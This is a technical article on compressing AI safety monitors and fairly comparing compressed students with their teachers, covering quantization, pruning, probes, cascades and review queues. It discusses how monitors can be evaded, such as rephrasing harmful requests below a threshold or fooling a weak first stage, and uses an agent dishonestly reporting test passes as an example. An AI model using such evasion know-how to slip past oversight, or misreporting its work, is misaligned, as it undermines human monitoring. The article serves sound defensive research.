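Kim and colleagues then changed the scale while keeping the answers and instructions fixed. They converted all grades to a range from 0 to 100 and compared 12 other scales with the 0-to-5 scale. On average, 14.2% of grades moved by more than 10 points. Some of this is a harmless change of units. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge's most common grade was 7.0, which converts to 80, while its most common grade on the 0-to-5 scale converts to 100. Only the second exceeds a threshold of 90, even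 if both scales put the answers in the same order.

Smaller judges were often more sensitive to the scale, but they didn't always rank answers worse. Kim and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each judge's scores separated correct answers from wrong ones on two sets of hard questions. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had an AUROC of 0.875 with 4 billion parameters and 0.879 with 27 billion. But switching from the 0-to-5 scale to one from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 88% of the smaller version's grades by more than 10 points, compared with 52% for the larger one. Llama 3.1 did rank worse at the smaller size, with an AUROC of 0.696 at 8 billion parameters and 0.888 at 70 billion. Kim and colleagues reported AUROC for each judge but not for each scale, so we can't tell from their results how much a coarse scale reduces ranking ability.

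*Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) measured that loss on a task much closer to safety monitoring. It found that output format can decide whether a compact auditor or a frontier judge looks better. The auditor has 146 million parameters and produces a continuous score. The judge, a frontier language model, normally answers yes or no. Both assessed the same 720 chatbot replies, half of them written under instructions to flatter the user, foster dependence or invent memories. Shin scored both on whether they could tell that a reply came from such instructions (exposure) and whether the bad behaviour appeared in it (manifestation).

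| AUROC | Exposure: auditor | Exposure: judge | Manifestation: auditor | Manifestation: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score, judge's verdict | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Both give scores | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Both give verdicts | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

With the usual formats, the auditor beats the judge on exposure. When both give scores or both give verdicts, the difference is no longer statistically significant. On manifestation, the judge gains 0.147 when it reports the probability of its "yes" token instead of the verdict, because the probabilities separate many replies that the verdicts left tied. Its strict verdicts flagged 71.6% of the replies that showed the behaviour and 0.4% of the others, so every reply it missed tied with almost all the harmless ones.

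Shin gave the judge a different question when asking it for an exposure score, so the gain on exposure doesn't come from the format alone. Another frontier judge supplied the manifestation labels, so part of the 0.958 may be agreement between similar models. Still, when a monitor is compressed, a small student that returns scores can look better than a large judge restricted to verdicts, even if the judge ranks cases better internally.

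### Quantization and flips

Quantization usually keeps the output format but changes the calculation that produces the output. It rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, and the many small rounding errors together shift the score by a different amount for each input. In the formula at the start, this shift is mostly e. The shift changes a verdict when it is larger than the case's margin, which is the distance between the case's score and the point where the verdict would change.

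In 2024, Dutta and colleagues proposed counting these flips in compressed language models, because answers can change even when accuracy stays the same. When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, 171 of its 800 answers to the public benchmark questions changed, but accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Of the changed answers, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 went from one wrong answer to another.

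Felicio asked whether total variation could predict the number of flips. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions, so it measures how far the probabilities moved. For a monitor with two possible answers, it equals |p − q|, the change in the probability of harm. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open language models, made with nine methods that include several kinds of quantization and pruning, as well as removing whole layers and adding random noise. At each position in a text, the original and the altered copy read the same preceding words, and Felicio checked whether their most probable next word differed.

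The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so an average change of 0.03 in probability goes with about 3% of decisions flipping. KL, which reports on compressed models use more often, had no such fixed relation to flips, and the number of flips per unit of its square root varied fourfold across models and texts. In a preregistered test on computer code, the relation for total variation held for all eight models. In a second test, with three new models and real compression software, it held for 37 of 38 copies, although the ratio fell below 1 on code for two of the models.

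A developer can measure total variation on live traffic because it requires no labels. But it doesn't show whether the scores changed in scale or in order. Halving every probability, for example, produces a large total variation but leaves the ranking unchanged. Flips have a related weakness, since a shifted threshold can produce many of them without making the ranking worse.

Khan and Tiwari checked Felicio's rule on Laya. For rounded weights, the median ratio was 0.92 on familiar cases and 1.83 on the public benchmark questions. Margins were small in 59% of the benchmark questions and 4% of the familiar cases. Removing layers moved the probabilities on familiar cases a long way but changed few decisions, and the ratio was only 0.07.

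The details of quantization matter as much as the number of bits, so a label such as "8-bit" is a poor guide to how well a monitor's decisions were preserved. Rounding Laya to 4 bits with one step size for each weight matrix changed 76% of its decisions on the synthetic cases. Using a separate step size for every 32 weights changed only 5.5%. A common 8-bit method, which also rounds the numbers passing through the network, changed 30%. One type of layer caused nearly all of those changes, and leaving those layers at full precision cut the figure to 2.9%.

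### Pruning and the score scale

Removing layers affected Laya differently. Khan and Tiwari tracked its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of cases with similar confidence. They then tried to reduce this error with a single temperature, chosen without labels to bring the compressed model's probabilities as close as possible to the original's.

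| Change to Laya | Flips, familiar cases | Flips, public benchmarks | ECE, synthetic cases | ECE after one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9% | – |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, in groups of 32 | 4.3% | 21.4% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| Top 4 layers removed | 0.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Top 6 layers removed | 0.9% | 9.1% | 39.2% | 3.6% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 2.5% | 24.2% | 55.5% | 3.6% |

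The 4-bit model would pass a calibration check and the model without its top six layers would fail, but the second would show fewer flips on familiar cases. With seven layers removed, Laya's average confidence in its chosen option fell from 92% to 35%, though it still chose the same option almost every time. A monitor damaged in this way could flag almost nothing at its old threshold.

Khan and Tiwari conclude that a model with its top layers removed still ranks its cases almost as well as before. They base this on the fact that recalibration brings the ECE back down, but a model can be well calibrated and still rank cases poorly. Another of their results suggests that the ranking did get worse. They tested how well confidence scores identify the cases on which the shortened and full models disagree. On familiar cases, the full model's margin had an AUROC of 0.90, while the confidence of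 the model without its top eight layers had an AUROC of only 0.64. Removing layers may have changed the order of the cases as well as rescaling the confidence scores, and only an AUROC against true labels would show how much.

Results for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. Removing six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions across all the test cases, but it changed 21.4% for a similar model built on a different network. Rounding to 4 bits affected the two models about equally.

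Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, reports ranking performance directly. The model predicts from dashcam video whether a collision will follow within about a second. Zhou switched off growing shares of the hidden units in its feed-forward layers, starting with those that mattered least to the prediction, and didn't retrain the model.

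After pruning removed half the units, balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 0.712 to 0.575, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC fell much less, from 0.793 to 0.753. The spread of the model's logits had shrunk to a third, so the old threshold no longer suited them. A new threshold, chosen on separate validation videos, brought balanced accuracy back up to 0.677. Ranking got much worse only under heavier pruning, with AUROC falling to 0.641 when 30% of the units were left and to 0.416, below chance, when 20% were left.

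With half the units left, AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.753. Zhou describes the ranking as nearly intact, but the drop matters for a monitor with a tight limit on false alarms. If the scores followed the normal model with equal spread, recall at a 10% FPR would fall from 45% to 38%. A new threshold could repair the larger loss that pruning caused, but not this smaller loss in ranking.

### What a probe's readout leaves out

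A probe replaces the teacher's calculation with a simple formula, so its limits depend on that formula. A linear probe computes a weighted sum with weights w and adds a constant b. This lets it add up evidence, but it can't represent a rule in which one fact reverses the meaning of another.

Suppose an agent reports whether its tests passed. The report is dishonest if it claims a pass after a failure or a failure after a pass. Let x1 be 1 if the agent claims a pass and x2 be 1 if the tests really passed, and suppose the activations contain only these two facts. To flag both kinds of dishonest report, the probe needs w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. To leave both kinds of honest report unflagged, it needs b < 0 and w1 + w2 + b < 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. No values of w1, w2 and b satisfy both, so the probe can succeed only if the model has already computed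 the mismatch and stored it as a separate feature.

Such a feature can exist at some layers and not others. Zhou trained linear probes at several layers of the video model. The probes distinguished approaching from retreating motion best at layer 4 (AUROC 0.88) and predicted collisions best at the last layer (AUROC 0.81). A poor result at one layer therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

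Many probes also average the activations over all tokens before scoring them, which is called mean pooling. For a linear probe, the score of the average equals the average of the token scores. Suppose ten tokens in a harmful passage score 8 each and all other tokens score 0. The average is 0.8 in a text of 100 tokens and 0.008 in a transcript of 10,000. A harmless transcript whose tokens all score 0.1 would rank between the two, so a threshold low enough to catch the long harmful transcript would also flag the harmless one. This is one reason to test probes on long inputs, as Google's researchers did with Gemini. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, except for what the model has already encoded about order in the activations.

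The readout can greatly affect performance even when the activations stay the same. Shin compared two readouts of the compact auditor's activations, one based on ordinary averaging and one on hyperbolic geometry, which suits hierarchical data. The hyperbolic readout's AUROC was 0.108 lower. If a probe is weak, researchers may therefore need to try a different readout before concluding that the activations can't support a good monitor.

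### Evidence from monitors and from other classifiers

Some losses follow from arithmetic, so they affect safety monitors as much as any other classifier. Tied scores can't rank cases, hard labels don't contain the teacher's margins, and averaging over a long transcript dilutes a short harmful passage. The size of these losses depends on the monitor. Shin's comparison of verdicts and scores gives a measured example from a related task, with labels from an automatic judge.

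The claims about quantization, pruning and small students are inferences from other models. Felicio studied next-word choice, Khan and Tiwari a general decision model, Abbasi network traffic and Zhou dashcam video. Rounding can reasonably be expected to affect mainly a monitor's borderline cases, removing layers to distort its score scale, and distillation to produce a student that follows its teacher least reliably on unfamiliar material. But the first two studies counted changes in a model's top choice, which for a monitor with two answers means a threshold of 0.5. A monitor with a 1% FPR may have its threshold far from 0.5, among the highest-scoring harmless cases, and neither study measured how compression reorders cases there.

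## Decide how the score will be used

A student can replace its teacher well in one system and poorly in another, because each use of the score depends on a different part of the ROC curve. A company might block everything above a fixed threshold, pass suspicious cases to a more expensive monitor, or have staff read the highest-scoring cases until they run out of time. It might also expect to change the threshold later. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) sorts such uses by whether each case is decided separately or competes with others for a limited number of places, and by whether the developer knows the threshold when choosing the model.

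The evidence on cascades comes from safety monitors. The closest measurements of review budgets come from a study of maths answers.

### Blocking at a fixed threshold

Threshold metrics have their best case here. Suppose a company blocks every exchange that scores above one threshold and never changes it. Let π be the base rate, H the recall and F the FPR, and scale the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Flores and colleagues' expected cost per exchange is then

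cost = c(1 − π)F + (1 − c)π(1 − H)

Nothing else about the monitor enters the formula, so when the threshold is fixed, only recall and FPR at that threshold matter, and AUROC is misleading. The verdict-copying student would do this job exactly as well as its teacher, even though its AUROC is only 0.929, compared with the teacher's 0.983. The d' = 2 student has almost the same AUROC as the verdict-copying student (0.921), but at the same 4.3% FPR it catches 61% of harmful exchanges instead of 90%.

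The true and false positive rates are useful only when reported together and measured on data like the traffic the monitor will face. Combining them into accuracy sets c to one half, which gives a missed bioweapons request the same weight as a wrongly blocked chemistry question. Accuracy was still the most common metric at two of the three 2024 conferences that Flores and colleagues surveyed.

Realistic data is harder to get. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. A student and teacher whose refusal rates match on a public dataset could also differ twofold after deployment.

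Attackers can also rephrase a harmful request until it scores below the threshold, and recall on a fixed test set doesn't show how far above the threshold the harmful cases were. A student whose harmful scores have half the teacher's spread and cluster just above the threshold can match the d' = 3 teacher's 90% recall, 4.3% FPR and 0.983 AUROC. If rephrasing then lowers every harmful score by one standard deviation of the harmless scores, the teacher's recall falls to 61% and the student's to 24%. Neither the threshold metrics nor AUROC would have shown this difference beforehand, so a blocking monitor needs tests by people who are trying to get past it.

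### Screening for a costlier monitor

The first stage of a cascade scores every input and passes on the suspicious ones. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones, in which a layer that needed little compute rejected most of the image before more compute-intensive layers processed the rest. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't block a user, so the company can set a much lower threshold. In the basic design, no other monitor sees the cases that the first stage drops, so later stages can't correct a miss.

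Suppose the company can pass 5% of harmless traffic to the second stage. In the normal model, that puts the threshold at 1.64 for both monitors. The d' = 3 monitor then passes on 91% of harmful cases, compared with 64% for the d' = 2 monitor. The second stage can't recover the harmful cases that a monitor doesn't pass on. To pass on 91% of them, the weaker monitor would also have to pass on 26% of harmless traffic.

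That would make the cascade about five times as expensive, because harmless traffic accounts for nearly the whole bill:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the first stage's FPR, the share of harmless cases it passes on. *StepShield* (2026) found the same result in monitoring AI agents, with fixed text patterns as the first stage and a language model as the second. When the share of misbehaving agents rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps passed on rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%.

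The first stage's recall, H1, is a ceiling. How far below it the cascade falls depends on whether the second stage, with recall H2, misses the same cases:

H1 + H2 − 1 ≤ recall of the cascade ≤ the smaller of H1 and H2

If the second stage alone catches 90% of harmful cases, the cascade catches 81–90% with the d' = 3 monitor as the first stage and 54–64% with the d' = 2 monitor. The two stages' separate catch rates can't narrow these ranges, so a tester has to run both stages on the same cases.

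In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues did this for requests about biological weapons. They trained their classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that red-teamers (people asked to attack the system) had used to get a harmful answer from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts looked harmful. The second stage was always the largest model, trained as a classifier. For the first stage, they compared smaller classifiers, several probes, and a copy of the main model with only its last layer retrained. To focus on low false-positive rates (FPRs), they measured the area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale for FPRs from 0.1% to 10%.

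One probe scores each token, smooths the scores with a moving average and keeps the highest value, which avoids the dilution that mean pooling causes. On its own, this probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the largest model. Used as first stages, the probe and the one-layer model each cut the system's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the largest model alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this was because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first stage screened out many of the second's false alarms. A monitor can therefore work well as a first stage even if it would be a poor replacement for the large classifier.

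The savings are calculated from illustrative costs, because the real ones depend on confidential details of the models. More importantly, nobody had tried to defeat these classifiers. The red-teamers had attacked other models without knowing about the detection methods. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker can avoid the strong stage entirely by getting the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless.

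*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a cascade that faced such attacks. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This result is for the whole system, not the first stage alone. The first stage passed on 5.5% of production traffic, about 110 times as much as the system refused. It flags too much traffic to block users directly, but it works as a screen.

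The paper's 3.5% figure for the system's compute overhead is a share of the compute Anthropic's previous system used, not of the compute used to run the chatbot. If the previous system added 23% to the chatbot's compute, as Anthropic had estimated earlier, the new one would add less than 1%.

The importance of the first stage's ranking depends on how the two stages' scores are combined. If the second stage's score replaces the first's, only one point on the first stage's ROC curve matters, and the order of the cases it passes on has no effect. Anthropic's production system instead uses a weighted sum of the two log-odds, with 0.55 on the first-stage probe and 0.45 on the larger second-stage classifier, so the probe's ranking of suspicious cases affects the final verdict more than the classifier's does. A compressed probe that passed on the same cases but ranked them badly would therefore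 harm this system, though it wouldn't affect one where the second score replaces the first.

Compressing the second stage is also risky. In *SilentCall* (2026), a very small judge cleared two malicious tool calls that the first stage had flagged, so detection was worse than with no judge.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

Some cascades send the cases on which the first stage is least certain to a second stage, and accept the first stage's verdict on the rest. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested this with probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The probes detect high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to serious harm. These include ordinary requests for medical advice, so the target is broader than misuse. On six test datasets, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language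 models used as monitors. At a 1% FPR, however, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users. They suggest using probes as initial filters, where an FPR of 20–40% may be acceptable and recall is much higher.

Their cascade ranks a batch of cases by probe score and sends the ones closest to the median to a language model. It then averages the two scores for those cases and keeps the probe's score for the rest. For every language model except the strongest, the combination had a higher AUROC than the probe or the language model alone. Using a trained Llama-3.1-8B monitor on only the 40% of cases closest to the median, and the probe on the rest, worked as well as using the monitor on every case.

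The routing rule depends on the balance of these datasets, in which half of the cases were high-stakes. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful, the median score falls among ordinary harmless exchanges. With a d' = 3 monitor, the middle 5% of scores would then include fewer than 0.1% of the harmful exchanges, and nearly everything passed to the language model would be harmless. A company that adopted this design would need a different rule for choosing which exchanges to pass on.

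Routing by uncertainty also fails to send confident mistakes to the larger model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how best to damage someone's car. The probe scored the request close to 0, while a larger model scored it close to 1. Because the probe was so confident, the request ranked 100th out of 128 by uncertainty and was not routed to the larger model. Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much the larger model would improve each score, and routed cases by that prediction. With at most 35% of cases sent to the larger model, this raised AUROC by 4.0 percentage points over McKenzie and colleagues' method. When cases are routed by uncertainty, a student has to rank well at both ends of its scale, because no other monitor checks its most confident scores.

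### Reading a queue from the top

With a review budget, the number of cases people can read replaces the threshold. Reviewers start with the highest score and stop when their time runs out. The table shows how many harmful exchanges they would find this way in a million exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful. It includes the verdict-copying student, whose tied alarms they would have to read in random order.

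| Exchanges reviewed | Teacher (d' = 3) | Student (d' = 2) | Verdict-copying student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 34 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 405 | 129 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 741 | 367 | 206 |
| 100,000 | 957 | 763 | 906 |

All three monitors can be set to 90% recall, and the student that copied all the teacher's verdicts also has the same FPR as the teacher. But if the team can read 1,000 exchanges, the teacher finds about three times as many harmful ones as the d' = 2 student and nearly twenty times as many as the verdict-copying student.

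Real budgets are near the top of this table or beyond it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week from AI agents working inside the company, and that people read about 50 of them. OpenAI's figures imply that it escalates 0.001–0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions for review. At Anthropic, software filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before people select any, so the monitor's score alone doesn't decide what they read. Even so, when people read one flagged transcript in 2,000, recall at the flagging threshold is a poor guide to what reaches them.

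*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compares a low-compute score with a judge's score when reviewers can check only 5% of answers. Three open language models solved maths problems from two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and then judged their own answers. The judge's score was the probability it gave to "yes, this is correct". The low-compute score came from a probe on the judge's activations, trained on answers marked right or wrong. For each score, the answers available for review were the 5% rated least likely to be correct.

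| Model and benchmark | Answers that were wrong | AUROC: probe | AUROC: judge | Errors found at 5% review: probe | Errors found at 5% review: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 0.879 | 0.848 | 48.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 0.858 | 0.873 | 40.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 0.813 | 0.697 | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 0.914 | 0.822 | 25.4% | 20.0% |
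| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 0.888 | 0.848 | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 0.865 | 0.696 | 10.1% | 8.0% |

The probe found more errors than the judge in all six settings, including the one where its AUROC was slightly lower. The size of the AUROC gap poorly predicted how many more errors the probe found. Llama on MATH had the largest gap, but the probe's share of errors found was only 2.1 percentage points higher than the judge's. Half of Llama's answers were wrong, so a 5% budget could cover at most 10.1% of the errors, and the probe reached that limit. Gemma on GSM8K had a much smaller AUROC gap, but the probe gained 22.5 points.

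Gulati and Wunder prove why the two measures can disagree. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, then

average share of errors found, over all budgets from 0 to 100% = π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC

AUROC therefore gives a review budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%. The probe's advantage also depended on the budget. On GSM8K, the difference between probe and judge was no longer statistically clear for Gemma and Qwen when reviewers could check 20% of answers. The same formula applies to safety monitors, with harmful exchanges in place of maths errors, but the sizes of the gains don't carry over because maths errors are far more common.

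Sometimes a less suspicious case is more worth a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues, for wrong answers from language models, that a queue should also account for the impact of an error, the cost of checking it and whether a reviewer can fix it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitor that has Claude assess each conversation right after replying and returns a separate priority score for human review. At a 1% FPR, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The 94% figure is more relevant to a team that reads only the worst cases, but it doesn't show how well the priority scores order those cases.

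### Moving the threshold later

Ordinary changes in a company can move the threshold, which the argument for threshold metrics assumed was fixed. Suppose a team can handle all the alarms that the d' = 3 teacher raises at 90% recall, about 44,000 per million exchanges. Traffic then doubles, but the team doesn't grow. With a stricter threshold, the teacher still catches 83% of harmful exchanges. The verdict-copying student gives all its alarms the same score, so the team has to drop half of them at random, and recall falls to 45%.

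A student can also be better than its teacher at lower FPRs and worse at higher ones. Suppose a student matches the teacher's 90% recall at 4.3% FPR, but its harmful scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. If the company tightens the FPR to 1%, the student catches 81% of harmful exchanges and the teacher 75%. If it loosens the FPR to 20%, perhaps because a new model makes misses more harmful, the student misses 3.1% and the teacher 1.5%. The company should therefore write down the lowest and highest FPR it might plausibly use before comparing the two. For separate decisions with an uncertain threshold, Flores and colleagues similarly recommend averaging the expected cost over only the plausible range of trade-offs between misses and false alarms.

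A cascade's escalation threshold needs the same attention. Pona and colleagues choose theirs with a statistical test that keeps the share of cases sent to the larger model within a set limit, with 90% confidence. That guarantee can fail if future traffic differs from the cases used for the test. A fixed quota, such as the top 1,000 cases each day, keeps the workload constant, but the score needed to enter the queue rises on busy days, even if nobody changes a setting.

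New traffic can change the ROC curve itself. When Gulati and Wunder trained their probe on one of two maths benchmarks and used it on the other, its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the target benchmark. The judge, which needed no such training, ranked answers better than the transferred probe in five of six comparisons. The models' numerical precision and maximum answer length also differed between the benchmarks, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. A policy change can have a similar effect. A student trained on an old definition of harm may score newly forbidden requests as low as harmless ones, so no practical threshold will catch them.

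## Set up a fair comparison of teacher and student

An engineer who can run both monitors and keep every score can still get a misleading comparison if the teacher supplied the labels, the harmless cases are too easy, or the test set is too small. The steps below are in the order the engineer would take them. The main worked example is a safety monitor, and several others come from AI judges and an older toxicity classifier.

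### Save raw scores

The engineer should save each monitor's score for every case at full precision, preferably as log-odds, because rounding can merge the highest scores into ties. The engineer should also decide in advance how to handle cases that produce no score. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asked judges to rate from 0 to 100 how likely an AI agent's action was to violate a safety policy. A refusal or malformed answer counted as 50, and a block by the provider's content filter counted as 100. Such rules change the ranking, so the engineer should report how many cases they affected.

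For a judge that answers yes or no, the engineer should save both the verdict and the score based on token probabilities. Gulati and Wunder count every token that expresses each answer, but one commercial interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. If no "yes" token is among them, the recorded score is 0, so many of the judge's most confident "no" answers could tie.

The same approach works for grades. Suppose a judge gives one case a 60% probability of grade 4 and 40% of grade 5, and another case 60% of grade 4 and 40% of grade 1. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected grades are 4.4 and 2.8. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the expected grade because it keeps more of the judge's assessment. *JudgeMoE* (2026) asks evaluators to report the range of scores, the rule for extracting them, and whether they came from token probabilities or from the judge's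 written answer.

### Get graded scores from a judge that returns only verdicts

Some judges return a verdict but no probabilities. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gets a whole trade-off curve from such a judge by asking it for a grade and then applying different thresholds to the grades.

Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on edited scientific claims. Some edits stretched a claim beyond its evidence, which a judge should notice, and others changed only the wording or layout, which it should ignore. Every judge got the same prompt and grading scale. The researchers then moved a cut-off through the grades, using the same rule for all judges. At each setting, they recorded the share of real changes the judge noticed and the share of harmless edits it ignored. For a safety monitor, these correspond to recall and one minus the false positive rate.

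They also prove that a judge can detect more changes than a rival at the default thresholds and still be worse at every matched setting. So they compared the judges at settings where each flagged at most 10% of the harmless edits. At those settings, the judges detected between 9% and 56% of the real changes.

Asking for grades doesn't guarantee a useful curve. All seven judges used at least seven different grades, but the number of usable cut-offs ranged from two to nine. GLM-4.7-Flash had two, and it repeated its grade 98% of the time when given the same item again. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nine but repeated its grade only 41% of the time. A tester should therefore have the judge grade a sample of cases twice. A model's name isn't enough to identify a judge, because some services route requests to several providers, which may run differently quantized versions. Chen and colleagues fixed the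 provider and repeated any request that went elsewhere.

A judge may also behave differently when asked for a grade, so the engineer should check that some cut-off on the grades reproduces most of its original verdicts. Even three grades are much better than two. Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that pass-or-fail verdicts don't change if all the scores move closer to the cut-off without crossing it. In tests on maths and science answers, Cole constructed 14 such changes, all of which were visible with three grades but not in the verdicts. In a monitor, a change like this would make harmful requests easier to rephrase past the threshold.

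### Run both monitors on the same cases

Both monitors should receive the same complete cases and shorten them only as they would in production. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used a teacher to label prompts of up to 512 tokens, but trained their 0.5-billion-parameter student with a limit of 128. A test set of short prompts would not show what such a student misses late in a long prompt.

The test should also use the exact version of the student that will run. On the main part of the benchmark, the same student's average F1 over seven harm categories fell from 0.503 at full precision to 0.467 after 8-bit quantization. The paper's speed figure for this student comes from the 8-bit version.

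When a monitor blocks an AI agent's action, it changes what the agent does next, and saved transcripts don't capture this effect. Ray ran an agent on 389 combinations of task and attack, with and without a small judge that could block its tool calls. In 34 of them, the attack succeeded only without the judge. In 5, it succeeded only with the judge, because blocking one action sometimes steered the agent into a different attack. A monitor that will block actions therefore needs live tests too.

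### Label the cases without the teacher

If the teacher supplies the test labels, its recall is 100% and its FPR is 0% by definition, and every teacher mistake the student corrects counts as an error by the student. In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' benchmark, the teacher missed 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful prompts. A student that caught all 1,520 would appear to have raised 1,520 false alarms under the teacher's labels.

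Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided this by taking their labels from the public benchmarks that supplied the prompts. However, they converted those labels to their own seven categories without measuring how well the result matches human judgement. They also chose this teacher partly because it scored best on the same benchmark, which may slightly inflate its score.

Chen and colleagues give a good example of how to collect human labels. Three people independently labelled all 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence had been edited or seeing any model's output. They had to quote the words that went beyond the evidence. The researchers set a minimum agreement rate of 75% in advance and excluded two types of edit that fell below it.

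Labeling cases by where they came from can mislead, though it is quicker. Ray's main test set has 132 items from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents. The 97 user requests count as harmless and the 35 attackers' goals count as harmful, but some of those goals look innocent when read alone. Judges from seven vendors agreed with one another more than with these labels, so a low AUROC here may be partly due to the labels.

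When harmful and harmless cases come from different sources, a monitor may also tell them apart by style. The engineer can check for this by training a simple classifier on surface features such as length and punctuation. Chen and colleagues did this for four public datasets of paired AI answers, and their classifier picked the preferred answer in 55–67% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On another dataset, whose labels followed from how each answer was generated, the classifier was right 99.6% of the time. If such a classifier can separate harmful cases from harmless ones, a high AUROC is weak evidence that either monitor recognises harm.

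### Include ordinary and hard harmless cases

Ordinary harmless traffic shows how many false alarms a monitor will raise in use. Harmless cases that look harmful, such as a question about how a poison works in a detective novel, test whether the monitor responds to more than alarming words. The engineer should report the FPR separately for each group, because a combined FPR depends on their proportions. A monitor that flags 0.5% of ordinary cases and 10% of hard ones has an FPR of 5.3% on an even mixture and 1.0% if one case in 20 is hard. The hard cases shouldn't come only from the teacher's past false alarms, since that would make the teacher look worse than it is.

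Matched pairs are especially useful because both cases share a topic and style. Ray built 123 pairs in which an agent makes the same tool call, but the instruction comes from the user in one version and from untrusted text in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored the untrusted-text version higher in 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3-billion-parameter judge did so in only 56%, because it scored both versions the same in 108 pairs.

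### Keep threshold-setting data apart from test data

If the engineer picks the threshold that gives exactly 1% FPR on the test cases, the threshold fits random variation in that sample, and the FPR in use may be higher. So the engineer needs to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the final results on another, with all rewordings of a request in the same set.

The data used to set the threshold must include harmless cases. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' development set had none, so lowering the threshold would always have looked like an improvement. They sensibly didn't tune on it and used 0.5 for every model, which they defend as equal treatment. But models can scale their scores differently, so the same threshold can be stricter for one than for another. It is fairer to give both monitors the same limit on false alarms, such as 1% of harmless traffic, and set each one's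 threshold to meet it.

### Report subgroups and unfamiliar data

A student can match its teacher on familiar test data but do much worse on other data. Google researchers documented this in *Lost in Distillation* (Chvasta, Lees and colleagues, 2022), before today's language-model monitors existed. They compressed BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model they had trained to detect toxic comments, into a simpler network with 8 million parameters. The table gives AUROCs for the teacher, a student trained partly on 20 million comments that the teacher had labelled, and the same small network trained without a teacher.

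| Test set | Teacher | Student | Small network, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments like the training data | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.965 |
| Sentences with swapped identity terms | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| HateCheck, a diagnostic test of hate-speech detection | 0.701 | 0.595 | 0.560 |
| Texts chosen to provoke false alarms | 0.651 | 0.547 | 0.538 |

The student's AUROC was 0.010 below the teacher's on familiar comments and about 0.10 below it on the other sets. The small network did slightly worse on all four sets when trained without a teacher, so most of the loss seems to come from its size or design. Chvasta and colleagues instead present it as a hidden loss caused by distillation. A company that replaces its teacher with the student loses the same amount of discrimination whatever the cause.

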